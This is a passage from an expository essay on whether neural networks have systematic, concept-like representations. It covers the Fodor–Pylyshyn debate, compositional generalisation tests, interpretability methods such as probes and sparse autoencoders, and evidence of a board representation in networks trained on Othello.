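Each of the four numbers in (3, 1, 4, −2) combines a contribution from John with one from Mary, so no portion of the vector stands for John alone. On the classical tape, by contrast, someone could cut out the piece containing "A". Yet the vectors for the two sentences combine the same people and roles by the same operation, so a network that can build one can also build the other, which is the link Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted explained.

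Smolensky proved that the readout can be exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors of two numbers allow only two such roles, so adding a role for the verb would require role vectors of at least three numbers. Similar roles can also interfere. If the lover were (1, 0) and the loved one (0.8, 0.6), reading out the lover with its own role vector would give John plus 0.8 times Mary, or (2.8, 3.4). The network could recover John exactly only with a specially calculated readout vector, here (1, −4/3).

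Smolensky's method also allows structures inside structures, as in "Bill thinks that John loves Mary". As structures grow beyond the network's capacity, accuracy declines gradually. This is a limited kind of productivity, and it fits Rumelhart and McClelland's observation that people lose track of heavily nested sentences.

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, found a flaw in Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument that helps explain why they missed this possibility. They had examined networks in which each concept has its own node, and claimed that spreading each concept over many units would change nothing. If they were right, no network could represent structure. But they agreed that a network can implement a symbolic computer, which does represent structure, so their argument would rule out networks they accepted as possible. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy,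 implementation and cognitive architecture*, also objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed connectionists avoid structured representations, when many had been trying to build them.

### Whether such a network only implements symbols

A vector might contain structure that the network cannot use. Fodor and McLaughlin argued in 1990 that a process can respond to the structure of a representation only if the representation explicitly contains its parts, which Smolensky's vectors do not. Chalmers tested this with active sentences such as "John loves Michael" and their passive forms ("Michael is loved by John"). Five possible words for each position gave 125 sentences of each kind. One network learned to compress every sentence into 13 numbers and recover the sentence from them. A second network learned to turn the 13 numbers for an active sentence directly into those for its passive form.

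Chalmers trained the second network on 75 pairs of sentences, then gave it the other 50 active sentences. All 50 of its outputs unpacked into the correct passive. It did equally well at turning passive sentences into active ones. A network that had only memorised the 75 pairs should have failed on new ones. The second network never extracted a representation of John and moved it to a new position, as a classical program would have to do.

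The experiment was small and rather easy. The first network had trained on all 250 sentences, so the test sentences were new only to the second network. The second had seen more than half of the possible pairs, and Chalmers acknowledges that people need fewer examples. The experiment is still a counterexample to the claim that a process cannot respond to structure without explicit parts.

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) present the third premise to Smolensky as a dilemma. If his networks cannot account for systematicity, they are inadequate as a theory of the mind. If they can, but only through processes that respond to the parts of mental representations, they merely implement a classical system.

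Smolensky did not want networks merely to implement symbolic programs, because they would then be just as brittle. He wanted them to weigh many soft constraints at once, so that symbolic rules would describe the result only approximately. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, also uses Smolensky's method to argue that a network can be systematic without implementing a classical system. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* agrees that the 1988 argument fails but holds that its conclusion survives the supposed counterexamples, including those of Smolensky and Chalmers.

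We can decide particular cases by looking at the network's errors. With the role vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), a purely symbolic description predicts the readout perfectly, so it is reasonable to say that the network implements symbols. With the overlapping roles, the symbolic description predicts "John", but the simple readout returns a mixture of John and Mary. The vectors explain this error, which the symbolic description leaves out. Whether a network implements symbols therefore depends partly on how closely its behaviour, including its mistakes, follows the symbolic rules.

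Chalmers adds that even if networks did implement a classical account of how thoughts combine, that would not amount to implementing a classical account of the whole mind, because perception, memory and judgments of similarity depend much less on combining parts. He imagines behaviourists, who explain behaviour by learned responses, telling cognitive psychologists that any theory that accounts for conditioning merely implements behaviourism. But conditioning is only a small part of what a theory of the mind must explain.

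The charge that a network merely implements a symbol system is also a weak objection to generative networks. It was aimed at connectionism as a new theory of the human mind. It doesn't show that a network can't think, because a network that implements a symbol system has what Fodor and Pylyshyn said thinking requires.

Fodor and McLaughlin's other objection is harder to answer. They conceded that someone could wire a network so that it can represent "John loves Mary" only if it can also represent "Mary loves John". But the same design would also allow a network that ties the first ability to an unrelated one. Connectionists had shown that networks can be systematic, but human minds seem to be systematic as a matter of natural law.

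Chalmers replied that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and that the test should be whether the systems that actually develop, under a normal range of conditions, become systematic. He admitted that connectionists could not yet show this. According to Hadley, if classical systems make systematicity necessary in some sense, then some networks do so in the same sense. Symbols make systematicity easy to achieve, but they guarantee it only when combined with suitable rules. For example, a programmer could write a grammar in which "John" may only be a subject and "Mary" only an object, and the program could then express "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John".

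### Tests of recombination

Later researchers could train networks and measure how systematic they became. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published an influential test, SCAN, in 2018. It consists of about 21,000 commands that combine a few verbs with words such as "twice", "left" and "after". A network must translate each command into a series of actions, so that "jump twice" becomes two jumps. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time.

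When the networks trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best one translated more than 99% of the rest correctly. Lake and Baroni then used a training set that contained "jump" only as a command on its own, but included other verbs in every combination, such as "walk twice". Anyone who had learned what "twice" means could have worked out "jump twice", but the best network translated only about 1% of the new "jump" commands correctly. In another test, the new commands required longer series of actions than any in training, and the best score was about 21%. Despite their high score on the random test, the networks had evidently not learned a general rule for "twice".

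In a 2023 *Nature* study, Lake and Baroni changed how a standard transformer was trained, giving it a long series of tiny artificial languages, each with its own word meanings and only a few examples. Meanings learned in one language were useless in the next, so the network could succeed only by learning to work out how new words combine. Lake and Baroni compared it with 25 people, who saw 14 examples of made-up instructions and then tried to carry out 10 new ones. The people gave the exact answer about 81% of the time and the network about 82%. The network also made some mistakes typical of people, such as assuming that every word stands for exactly one item in the answer.

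This result bears on both sides of the 1988 argument. The network had no built-in symbols, yet it recombined words about as well as people did. The people's mistakes also show that human performance falls short of an ideal symbol system, at least on an unfamiliar task. But Millière and Buckner report that critics, including Woydt and colleagues in 2025, found the network's skill brittle. It failed on trivial variations of structures it had learned, its success depended on which label had which meaning, and it could not handle more repetitions than its training had included. Millière and Buckner point out that the verdict depends partly on whether the network is compared with an ideal rule-follower or a person. Failing on trivial variations counts against the network by either standard, unless people fail on them too.

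Networks are generally better at putting known words into familiar structures than at forming new structures. Millière and Buckner note that on artificial tests, standard transformers score almost perfectly when only the words change, but at first failed almost completely when the structure was new. For example, a model might train on sentences like "Emma ate the cake on the table", in which "on the table" describes the object, and then fail on "The cake on the table burned", in which it describes the subject. Later work traced some of these failures to quirks of the tests, such as an accidental link in the training data between a structure and its position in the sentence. When researchers rewrote the training data to remove such links without changing its meaning, the same kind of transformer improved considerably.

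The SCAN scores are out of date. Today's large models write working programs and have begun to solve open problems in mathematics, and they could hardly do either without combining familiar elements in new ways. It is harder to say how general this ability is. Lake and Baroni could keep their small networks from seeing "jump twice" in training, but nobody can do this with a large model, because its training text contains almost every common construction. Researchers therefore still train smaller models on controlled data and also look for the mechanism inside trained models.

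Both approaches have produced evidence of real structure. Millière and Buckner describe work by Ahuja and colleagues (2025) on models trained only on text in which the verb comes directly after its subject. The models still chose the right singular or plural verb in new sentences where many words separated the two. They had learned something more general than matching each verb to the nearest noun, although that rule would also have fitted the training text.

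Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how a transformer keeps track of variables by training it on short programs that set some variables to numbers and others to the values of earlier variables, such as "a = 5" followed by "b = a". The network had to give the value of one variable. At first it guessed, then it relied on a crude preference for early lines, and finally it kept that preference but also learned to follow the chain of variables where the preference failed. Millière and Buckner explain that it used its vector space as addressable memory, from which specialised parts of the network could fetch a value. Storing a value under a name and retrieving it later is a basic operation of symbolic computing, but this network learned it through training. Tang and colleagues (2025) traced the whole procedure by which another transformer recombined elements in an artificial task, and found separate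 components that passed on information about position and retrieved the inputs of a function.

These were small models with artificial tasks. In existing language models, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found a related mechanism for keeping track of which property belongs to which thing. Suppose a text says that Ann lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome. The model adds one "binding" vector to its representations of Ann and Paris, and a different one to those of Bob and Rome, so that the shared vector marks each pair as belonging together. Smolensky's method multiplies vectors instead of adding them, but both methods record the pairings in numbers spread over many units. Millière and Buckner conclude that transformers can learn systematic computations, but leave open whether this amounts to a classical symbol system.

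### Systematicity from design and from training

The evidence no longer supports the claim that a network must either have symbols built in or be unsystematic. But Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that systematicity needs an explanation, and the explanation for a trained network differs from the one for a classical system. In a classical system with a suitable grammar, the ability to represent "Mary loves John" follows from the design. A transformer's design allows both systematic and unsystematic networks, and training determines which results.

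Training tends somewhat to favour systematic networks. Most of the text was written by people who combine words systematically, and a network of limited size can predict that text better with one mechanism that works for any pair of names than with a separate record for each pair. For example, the transformer that learned to follow chains of variables at first had a crude preference for early lines, which gave wrong answers for some programs, and further training added a more systematic mechanism that handled them. But training favours only the kinds of combination it rewards. The SCAN networks learned nothing general about "jump" because their training never rewarded them for combining it with anything. Lake and Baroni's later network learned to recombine words because its training rewarded exactly that, and it struggled when a task required more repetitions than its training had included.

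This affects what an observer can infer from a single success. If a person understands "John loves Mary", an observer can safely assume they also understand "Mary loves John". For a network, that assumption depends on how strong the evidence is that its training favoured a general mechanism, or that it contains one. Chalmers left open whether human systematicity is innate or develops through experience. If experience plays a large part, people also owe some of their systematicity to training.

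## Concept-like features inside trained networks

Behaviour alone rarely shows whether a network has one general mechanism or many special-purpose ones, so researchers also search its activations, the network's internal activity, for anything that resembles a concept. They usually call this a feature, meaning a direction in the activations that tracks some property of the input. A feature might track the past tense, errors in computer code or a particular bridge. The weakest evidence is a correlation between the feature's activity and the property. The evidence is stronger if the feature responds to little else, and strongest if changing the feature changes the network's output in the expected way.

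### Probes and directions

A probe is a small program that learns to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. To find out whether a language model represents tense, a researcher runs the model on sentences in the past and present tense and records an activation vector for each. A linear probe learns one weight for every number in the vector and classifies the sentence as past tense if the weighted sum exceeds a threshold. If the probe also classifies new sentences accurately, the activations contain information about tense that a single weighted sum can extract.

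Testing on new sentences matters because, with vectors of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can almost always match any labels on 4,097 sentences, even labels assigned by coin toss. A probe that passes the test may still have found the researcher's concept rather than the model's, because the information may be only a by-product of something else, such as the words "yesterday" and "now", and the model may not use it. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) point out that an image generator's activations must contain information about every visible object, because the later layers produce the picture from those activations alone. They therefore asked whether a separable part of the network was responsible for each object.

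Linear probes succeed often enough to have encouraged a general claim, the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent meaningful properties as directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, state it exactly. Each feature has a direction W, and when features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation vector is

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Only this last step has to be linear. The network may need a long and complicated calculation to determine whether a feature is present.

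A well-known example comes from word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The usual test overstates the result somewhat, because it excludes the three input words as answers. A better reason to expect networks to represent concepts as directions is that each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so a unit in the next layer can detect a direction in one step. However, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions rather than one.

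### More features than dimensions

A space of n dimensions can contain at most n directions that are all at right angles to one another, but a language model plausibly tracks far more than n properties. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles.

For example, a network could represent three features in a plane with the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature's strength, the network multiplies each number in the activation vector by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the products. If only A is present, at strength 1, the reading for B is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, although it should be zero. This error is called interference. In this case, a unit that turns negative sums into zero removes it.

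| Features present | Activation vector | Readings for A, B and C | With negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme reproduces a feature perfectly when it is present alone, halves the strength of each when two are present, and loses all three when they are present together. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each is present 5% of the time, independently of the others. Two or more coincide in about 0.7% of cases, and the average squared error, summed over the three features, is about 0.004. If the network instead stored A and B at right angles and always guessed C's average value, the error would be about 0.048, twelve times as large. When each feature is present half the time, superposition does worse, with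 an error of 0.56 against 0.25.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were common, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon. Language has many rare features, since most words have nothing to do with any particular person or bridge. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with thousands of units could hold far more features than units. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over from their toy networks to real ones.

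Superposition would explain why single units in language models are so hard to interpret, since each contributes to many directions. It might also explain some of the adversarial images that Boge uses as evidence against concepts. Elhage and colleagues found preliminary evidence of this link. Faint noise across a whole picture could add many small amounts of interference that together activate the wrong feature. If so, the network that misclassified a panda as a gibbon may have had a panda feature but stored it too close to others.

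### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs labels, so it can find only what a researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. It is a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a small number of parts. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized model. It works as follows:

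1. Researchers run the model on a large body of text and record the activation vector x at one layer for every token. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer, where they expected abstract features.
2. An encoder computes a strength for each candidate feature, fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ), where eᵢ and cᵢ are learned weights and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.
3. A decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up learned directions, x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
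4. Training adjusts all these weights to make the loss below as small as possible.
5. Researchers read the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a label.

The loss, averaged over tokens, is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which keeps most of them at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term includes the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

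Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million candidate features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on a token on average, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. The remaining variation, up to 35%, may contain features that the method missed. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the candidates were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use.

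Researchers choose the number of candidate features, and this choice affects what they find. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest autoencoder split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. The loss favors some changes of this kind. Suppose a model stores "red" and "square" as two perpendicular directions, and a text about a red square activates both with strength 1. If an autoencoder uses both features, the penalty is 2λ. If it uses a single "red square" feature, it rebuilds the same vector equally well, but the penalty is only 1.41λ. The autoencoder may therefore merge two properties that the model keeps separate, if red squares are common enough. Chanin and colleagues (2024) described a related fault called absorption, in which a feature, such as one for words that begin with S, doesn't activate on a particular word because that word has its own feature.

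Human categories also vary in breadth, since people can think about a city or one of its districts. Templeton and colleagues found that how often a concept occurs is systematically related to how large an autoencoder must be to have a feature for it, so the splitting is at least orderly. But if the size of the autoencoder determines whether researchers find one "San Francisco" feature or eleven narrower ones, finding either does not show which the model uses.

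The features also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data from the same model, with different random starting weights, and in one case only about 30% of the features matched. Shani (2026) reports in *From Found to Designed* that later work found the reproducible features concentrated in a fairly small set of representations that matter most to how the model functions. This is a partial defence, since it suggests that researchers could filter out the unreliable features by repeating the training.

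### Whether features fit their labels

The best-known feature in Claude 3 Sonnet tracks the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 instances of the feature's activity fitted this label. Strong activity consistently fitted it well, but weak activity also occurred for other landmarks and similar bridges. It was harder to measure whether the feature responds whenever the bridge comes up. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and this feature had the highest average activity in every one. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text.

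Other features took more work to label. One responded to the misspelt variable "rihgt" in programs written in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it was not a general typo detector. Because it also responded to division by zero, Templeton and colleagues concluded that it tracked a broad variety of errors in code, not just typos.

However, automatic ratings can mislead. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and in many settings the features scored about as well as those from trained transformers. A random transformer has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on its input words, so a feature can respond only to the word "bridge" and be easy to label. A high score therefore does not show that the model learned the feature or uses it.

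More abstract features are harder to explain in this way. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for functions that add. In a computer program, the feature responded to the meaningless name "bar" when "bar" stood for a function that added two numbers, but not when "bar" stood for one that multiplied them, so the name alone could not explain the response. The feature also responded when "bar" only called another function that did the adding.

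Another criticism of autoencoders is that simpler methods often do as well. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers on 113 datasets and found that those built on autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over ordinary methods such as linear probes on the raw activations. In a test called AxBench, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that asking a model to mention a concept steered it better than any method that altered its activations. A direction computed from the difference between average activations also detected concepts better than autoencoders did.

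These results are stronger evidence against autoencoders as a tool than against the existence of features. A linear probe on raw activations can succeed on new text only if some direction carries the information, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. Autoencoders still have the advantage that they can reveal properties nobody had thought to test for.

### Switching features on and off

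Bau and colleagues studied an image generator from a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to make pictures that a second network cannot tell from real ones. They first compared the area of the picture where each unit was active with the areas that an image-labelling program marked as trees, tables and other objects. One unit's active area matched dining tables of many colours, materials and shapes, seen from different angles. This was only a correlation, so they searched a layer of 512 units for the 20 that most affected each kind of object, and forced those units off or on.

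Turning off the right 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from pictures of conference rooms. Tables and chairs became smaller or fewer but rarely vanished, perhaps because nearly every conference room in the training data had them. When the researchers forced the door units on, using the same values each time, a door appeared on a building in a size and style that suited the wall. They could not make a door appear in the sky or on a tree. Later layers evidently suppressed the signal, though Bau and colleagues could not explain how. Bau described what such networks learn as "very closely reminiscent of concepts that humans have given words to" in MIT Technology Review's *A neural network can learn to organize the world it sees* (2019).

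Templeton and colleagues similarly altered Claude 3 Sonnet by fixing its Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value. When someone asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version, which steered conversations on any topic back to the bridge.

The demonstration became famous, but it is limited evidence of how the model ordinarily works. The model never activates the direction at ten times its normal maximum by itself, and a direction that takes over the output when amplified that much might play only a minor part at normal strength. Experiments with the code features are more informative because their effects were more specific. When the researchers forced the error feature to a large negative value, the model predicted the output that a faulty program would have produced without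 its bug. When they forced the addition feature on, the model answered that a program multiplying 1 by 2 would print 3, and explained that the function returned the sum.

These experiments also used exaggerated values. However, Templeton and colleagues estimated each feature's influence while the model worked normally on a program that involved addition, and the addition feature was among the ten most influential. There is therefore evidence of all three kinds for this feature.

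### Features that languages and models share

If a model has a concept of smallness, it should use that concept whether the text says "small" or "petit". Anthropic tested this in 2025 with circuit tracing, which follows the chain of features that leads from a prompt to an answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the company's summary, reports that when researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same features for smallness and for opposites became active and led to a feature for largeness. Other features, specific to each language, then determined which word came out. The researchers also replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, or those for "small" with those for "hot", and the answers changed accordingly in all three languages.

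In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and likewise found highly similar features, followed by language-specific decoding. *The Same but Different* reports that English and Chinese models use the same circuit for a grammatical process common to both languages. This held even for models each trained on only one of the languages, so texts that mix the two cannot be the whole explanation.

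However, a model can have features for the parts of a question that are shared across languages and still be unable to use them equally well in each one. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Bridging the Language Gap*, describe models that correctly answer a question requiring several facts in English but fail on the same question in another language.

Other researchers compare whole systems of concepts. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. Llama 3 70B found the exact word about 80% of the time after one worked example and 89% after 24. The similarities between its internal vectors for different concepts correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings in a standard test, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word one fixed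 vector. When people picked the odd one out of three objects, the model's vectors predicted their choice 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The models that were best at finding the word also organised concepts in the ways most similar to one another.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied how context changes this organisation in 23 open models. They placed about a thousand words in a neutral sentence and in sentences that drew attention to, for example, sensory properties or feelings. Context moved different concepts' vectors in different directions. No single direction accounted for more than about 15% of the variation in the movements, and abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones. The pattern was still similar across models, so the movements in one model helped predict those of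 held-out words in another.

Hu and colleagues conclude that a fixed vector is a useful approximation to a concept but leaves out something meaningful. This complicates the linear representation hypothesis without refuting it, since a word's vector could move because context adds other features to it. The similarity between models is good evidence that their shared organisation comes from language and the world rather than from accidents of one training run. But this evidence is correlational, and some parts of that organisation might not affect the output.

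### Concepts as hidden causes of text

None of this explains why training to predict text should produce directions for concepts. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, offer a mathematical answer. They treat a concept as a hidden variable with a few possible values, such as past or present tense, and suppose that a set of these variables generates the text. They then prove that, under certain conditions, a network that predicts the next token well has activations of approximately this form:

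activations ≈ A × [log-probabilities of each concept's values, given the text] + b

Here A is a fixed table of weights and b is a constant. In this picture, a direction measures how strongly the text supports a concept. If the text makes the past tense 90% probable, the difference between the two log-probabilities is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. At 99% it is about 4.6. This fits Templeton and colleagues' suggestion that weak activity might indicate low confidence that a concept is present.

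Liu and colleagues built a new extraction method on this result and compared it with sparse autoencoders on 27 contrasts that each changed a single concept. The new method's features correlated at about 0.70 to 0.80 with directions derived from labelled examples, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for the autoencoders' features. The models were small, with at most 2.8 billion weights. With only a few training examples from each of Kantamneni's 113 datasets, the new method often scored higher, but not by a statistically significant margin.

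The theorem explains how concepts could become directions, but it cannot show that a model's concepts are the same as ours. It assumes from the start that human-interpretable variables generate the text and that the text almost completely determines their values. The test has the same limitation, because people chose the 27 contrasts. If a model relied on a property that nobody has a word for, neither the theorem nor the test would reveal it.

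### Which criteria the features meet

Features do well on Newen and Bartels's four conditions for having a concept. The bridge feature is stable across varied instances, since it responds to names, descriptions and pictures. Claude also represents other properties of the same object, since the bridge activates a feature for popular tourist attractions. The addition feature tracks what "bar" does rather than how it looks, so it picks out a property that doesn't stand out in the stimulus.

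The similarities that Xu and colleagues measured suggest that concepts also have their place among the right alternatives, which is the fourth condition, but this evidence is only correlational. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) add evidence from learning. They taught models real facts under invented names, so that the concepts were new. When GPT-2 Large learned a concept alongside the most closely related ones, it later gave the right answers an average probability of 0.58, compared with 0.76 when it learned the concept alongside the least related ones. Related concepts evidently compete for the same resources, which would be surprising if the model stored each one separately.

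*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses the view that training creates a difference between correct and incorrect use. On this view, training keeps an internal state because it helps the model predict, so the state has a function that it can fail to perform. The bridge feature would then be in error when it makes the model describe itself as a bridge. But none of these experiments tests whether the model can detect its own mistakes, as Newen and Bartels require.

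Some direct evidence supports recombination. In the experiment on opposites, researchers could change the operation and the word separately, and the model combined the new parts correctly. However, a handful of successful swaps cannot establish Evans's much stronger generality constraint. Autoencoders are also poorly suited to testing this because their loss can favour merged features such as "red square".

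There is less evidence that models can use a concept independently of their current input, since researchers mostly find features by looking at texts that mention the concept. In one exception, researchers used circuit tracing to study Claude writing rhyming verse and found that features for possible rhyme words became active before it began the line that would end with one of them. The prompt called for a rhyme but contained none of those words.

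Boge and Shea require more than any of these tests does, because they want the same concept to be available for many different tasks and to gain new links over time. Features that respond to several languages, to pictures and to both examples and abstract discussion go well beyond the narrow proxies that Boge describes, but the failures that Sun and colleagues report show that availability across tasks is incomplete. At least some features therefore qualify as concepts on the less demanding accounts, while the question remains open on Evans's and Boge's.

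### Designing concepts in

Shani argues that the features researchers recover fall far short of human concepts, which are hierarchical, combine systematically and stay stable across occasions and individuals. A language model's architecture guarantees none of these properties. She therefore proposes that developers build concepts into models, and she classifies the methods by the stage at which they add concepts and by whether the concepts come from the model itself or from a human source, such as a database of facts.

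One approach changes the training objective, so that a model predicts a meaning that several words share instead of a specific token. Another changes the architecture, as in a concept bottleneck model, which must first predict a set of named concepts and then base its answer on them. For example, it might predict whether an X-ray shows bone spurs before grading the arthritis, and a doctor who disagreed about the spurs could correct that prediction and see how the grade changed. Shani notes that changing the objective is fairly easy but leaves the network opaque, whereas changing the architecture makes concepts easy to inspect and edit but requires larger changes to the model.

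Her evidence that current models lack stable concepts is weaker than her point about guarantees. She concludes that much of the structure belongs to individual models because autoencoder features are unreliable. But Paulo and Belrose obtained different features from the same model, so their result shows a weakness in the extraction method. Xu, Hu and their colleagues found similarities between separately trained models, which suggests that the underlying organisation is more stable than the features autoencoders recover from it.

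People who rely on a model would still benefit from a guarantee, but designing concepts into the model provides only part of one. Shani concedes that explicit concepts do not necessarily combine by reusable rules, and that fixing concepts too early may erase distinctions a model would otherwise learn. A model restricted to named concepts, like Winston's arch program, would be easier to understand, but it could not use the unnamed properties behind Boge's "Actually Smart Hans" problem.

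## Whether networks learn rules and world states or only shortcuts

Most of the features described so far track one thing each, such as a bridge or an error in a program. A network could track many things separately without modelling how they are related. It might have a feature for rain and another for wet streets, but nothing that connects the two. Beckmann and Queloz therefore distinguish having concepts from two further achievements: keeping track of the changing facts of a situation, and finding a compact principle behind many facts.

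### How to tell a world model from a shortcut

A world model is an internal representation that a system uses to predict and whose structure matches that of some situation. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines it more exactly as a representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generates the data. A shortcut is a rule of thumb that fits the training cases without capturing what produces them.

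A world model and a shortcut can predict equally well. For example, a walker starts on the leftmost of five squares in a row and moves one square left or right at a time. A network is given only lists of moves and must continue them without taking the walker off the row. It could track the walker's position, which would be a small world model. Or it could always reverse the last move, which is a shortcut. The shortcut never breaks the rules, because the walker can always return to the square it just left.

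Four tests can tell them apart:

- The same state reached in different ways. R R L and R L R both lead to the second square, so the network should allow the same moves after both. The shortcut allows only R after the first list and only L after the second.
- Different states. R R L leads to the second square and R L to the first. The walker can go left only from the second square, but the shortcut treats both lists alike.
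- Editing. If researchers change the recorded position from the second square to the first, the network should stop proposing L.
- A new task. After a few examples, the network should be able to answer other questions about the position, such as whether the walker is on the middle square.

### A board inside a network trained on Othello moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore does not directly show which player holds each square.

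In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each square was a token, and the network received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. In new games, its most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. A network trained on the remaining games still predicted illegal moves 0.02% of the time.

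They then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, which seemed to count against the idea that networks represent properties as directions. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A direction that means "black" on one turn therefore means "white" on the next, which is why linear probes for black did poorly. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right more than 99% of the time.

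However, Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that the activations might contain only the list of moves, and that the probe might have learned the rules of Othello and computed the board from those moves. The editing test deals with this objection. Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors per position fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, so the network could not have taken the answer from remembered games. Nanda and colleagues got similar results simply by adding a "mine" or "yours" vector at each layer.

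The network therefore has a world model in the sense that it represents the board and uses that representation. It is less clear whether it has also learned the rules in a general form. A person can state the trapping rule once for all squares and directions, but Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, found that many units seem to apply local versions of it. For example, a unit might become active when a particular square is empty, the next square on a diagonal holds an opponent's disc and the one after that holds the player's own. Short rules of this kind accurately described 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer. When Singh and colleagues switched off the units for one pattern, moves that were legal because of that pattern lost much more probability than moves legal for another reason. But most of the moves kept a good part of their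 probability, so the network must also have other mechanisms.

The network also seems to use different methods at different stages of a game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. A simpler rule might be enough when few squares are empty. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% near the end. Li and colleagues reported a much lower error rate, but the two results are compatible because that rate counts only the most probable move.

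Later studies have strengthened the evidence that networks trained on Othello represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they developed very similar representations of the board. After training on the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, but about 3% to 6% of the time when they had to produce two moves in a row. Chawla and colleagues trained single networks on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. The vectors that edited a network's representation of the board in one game worked nearly as well in the other. When the second game was ordinary Othello with scrambled names for the squares, a single rotation brought the two sets of vectors almost exactly into line.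 The board representation is therefore not tied to particular tokens or to one set of rules.

### A rule for adding on a clock

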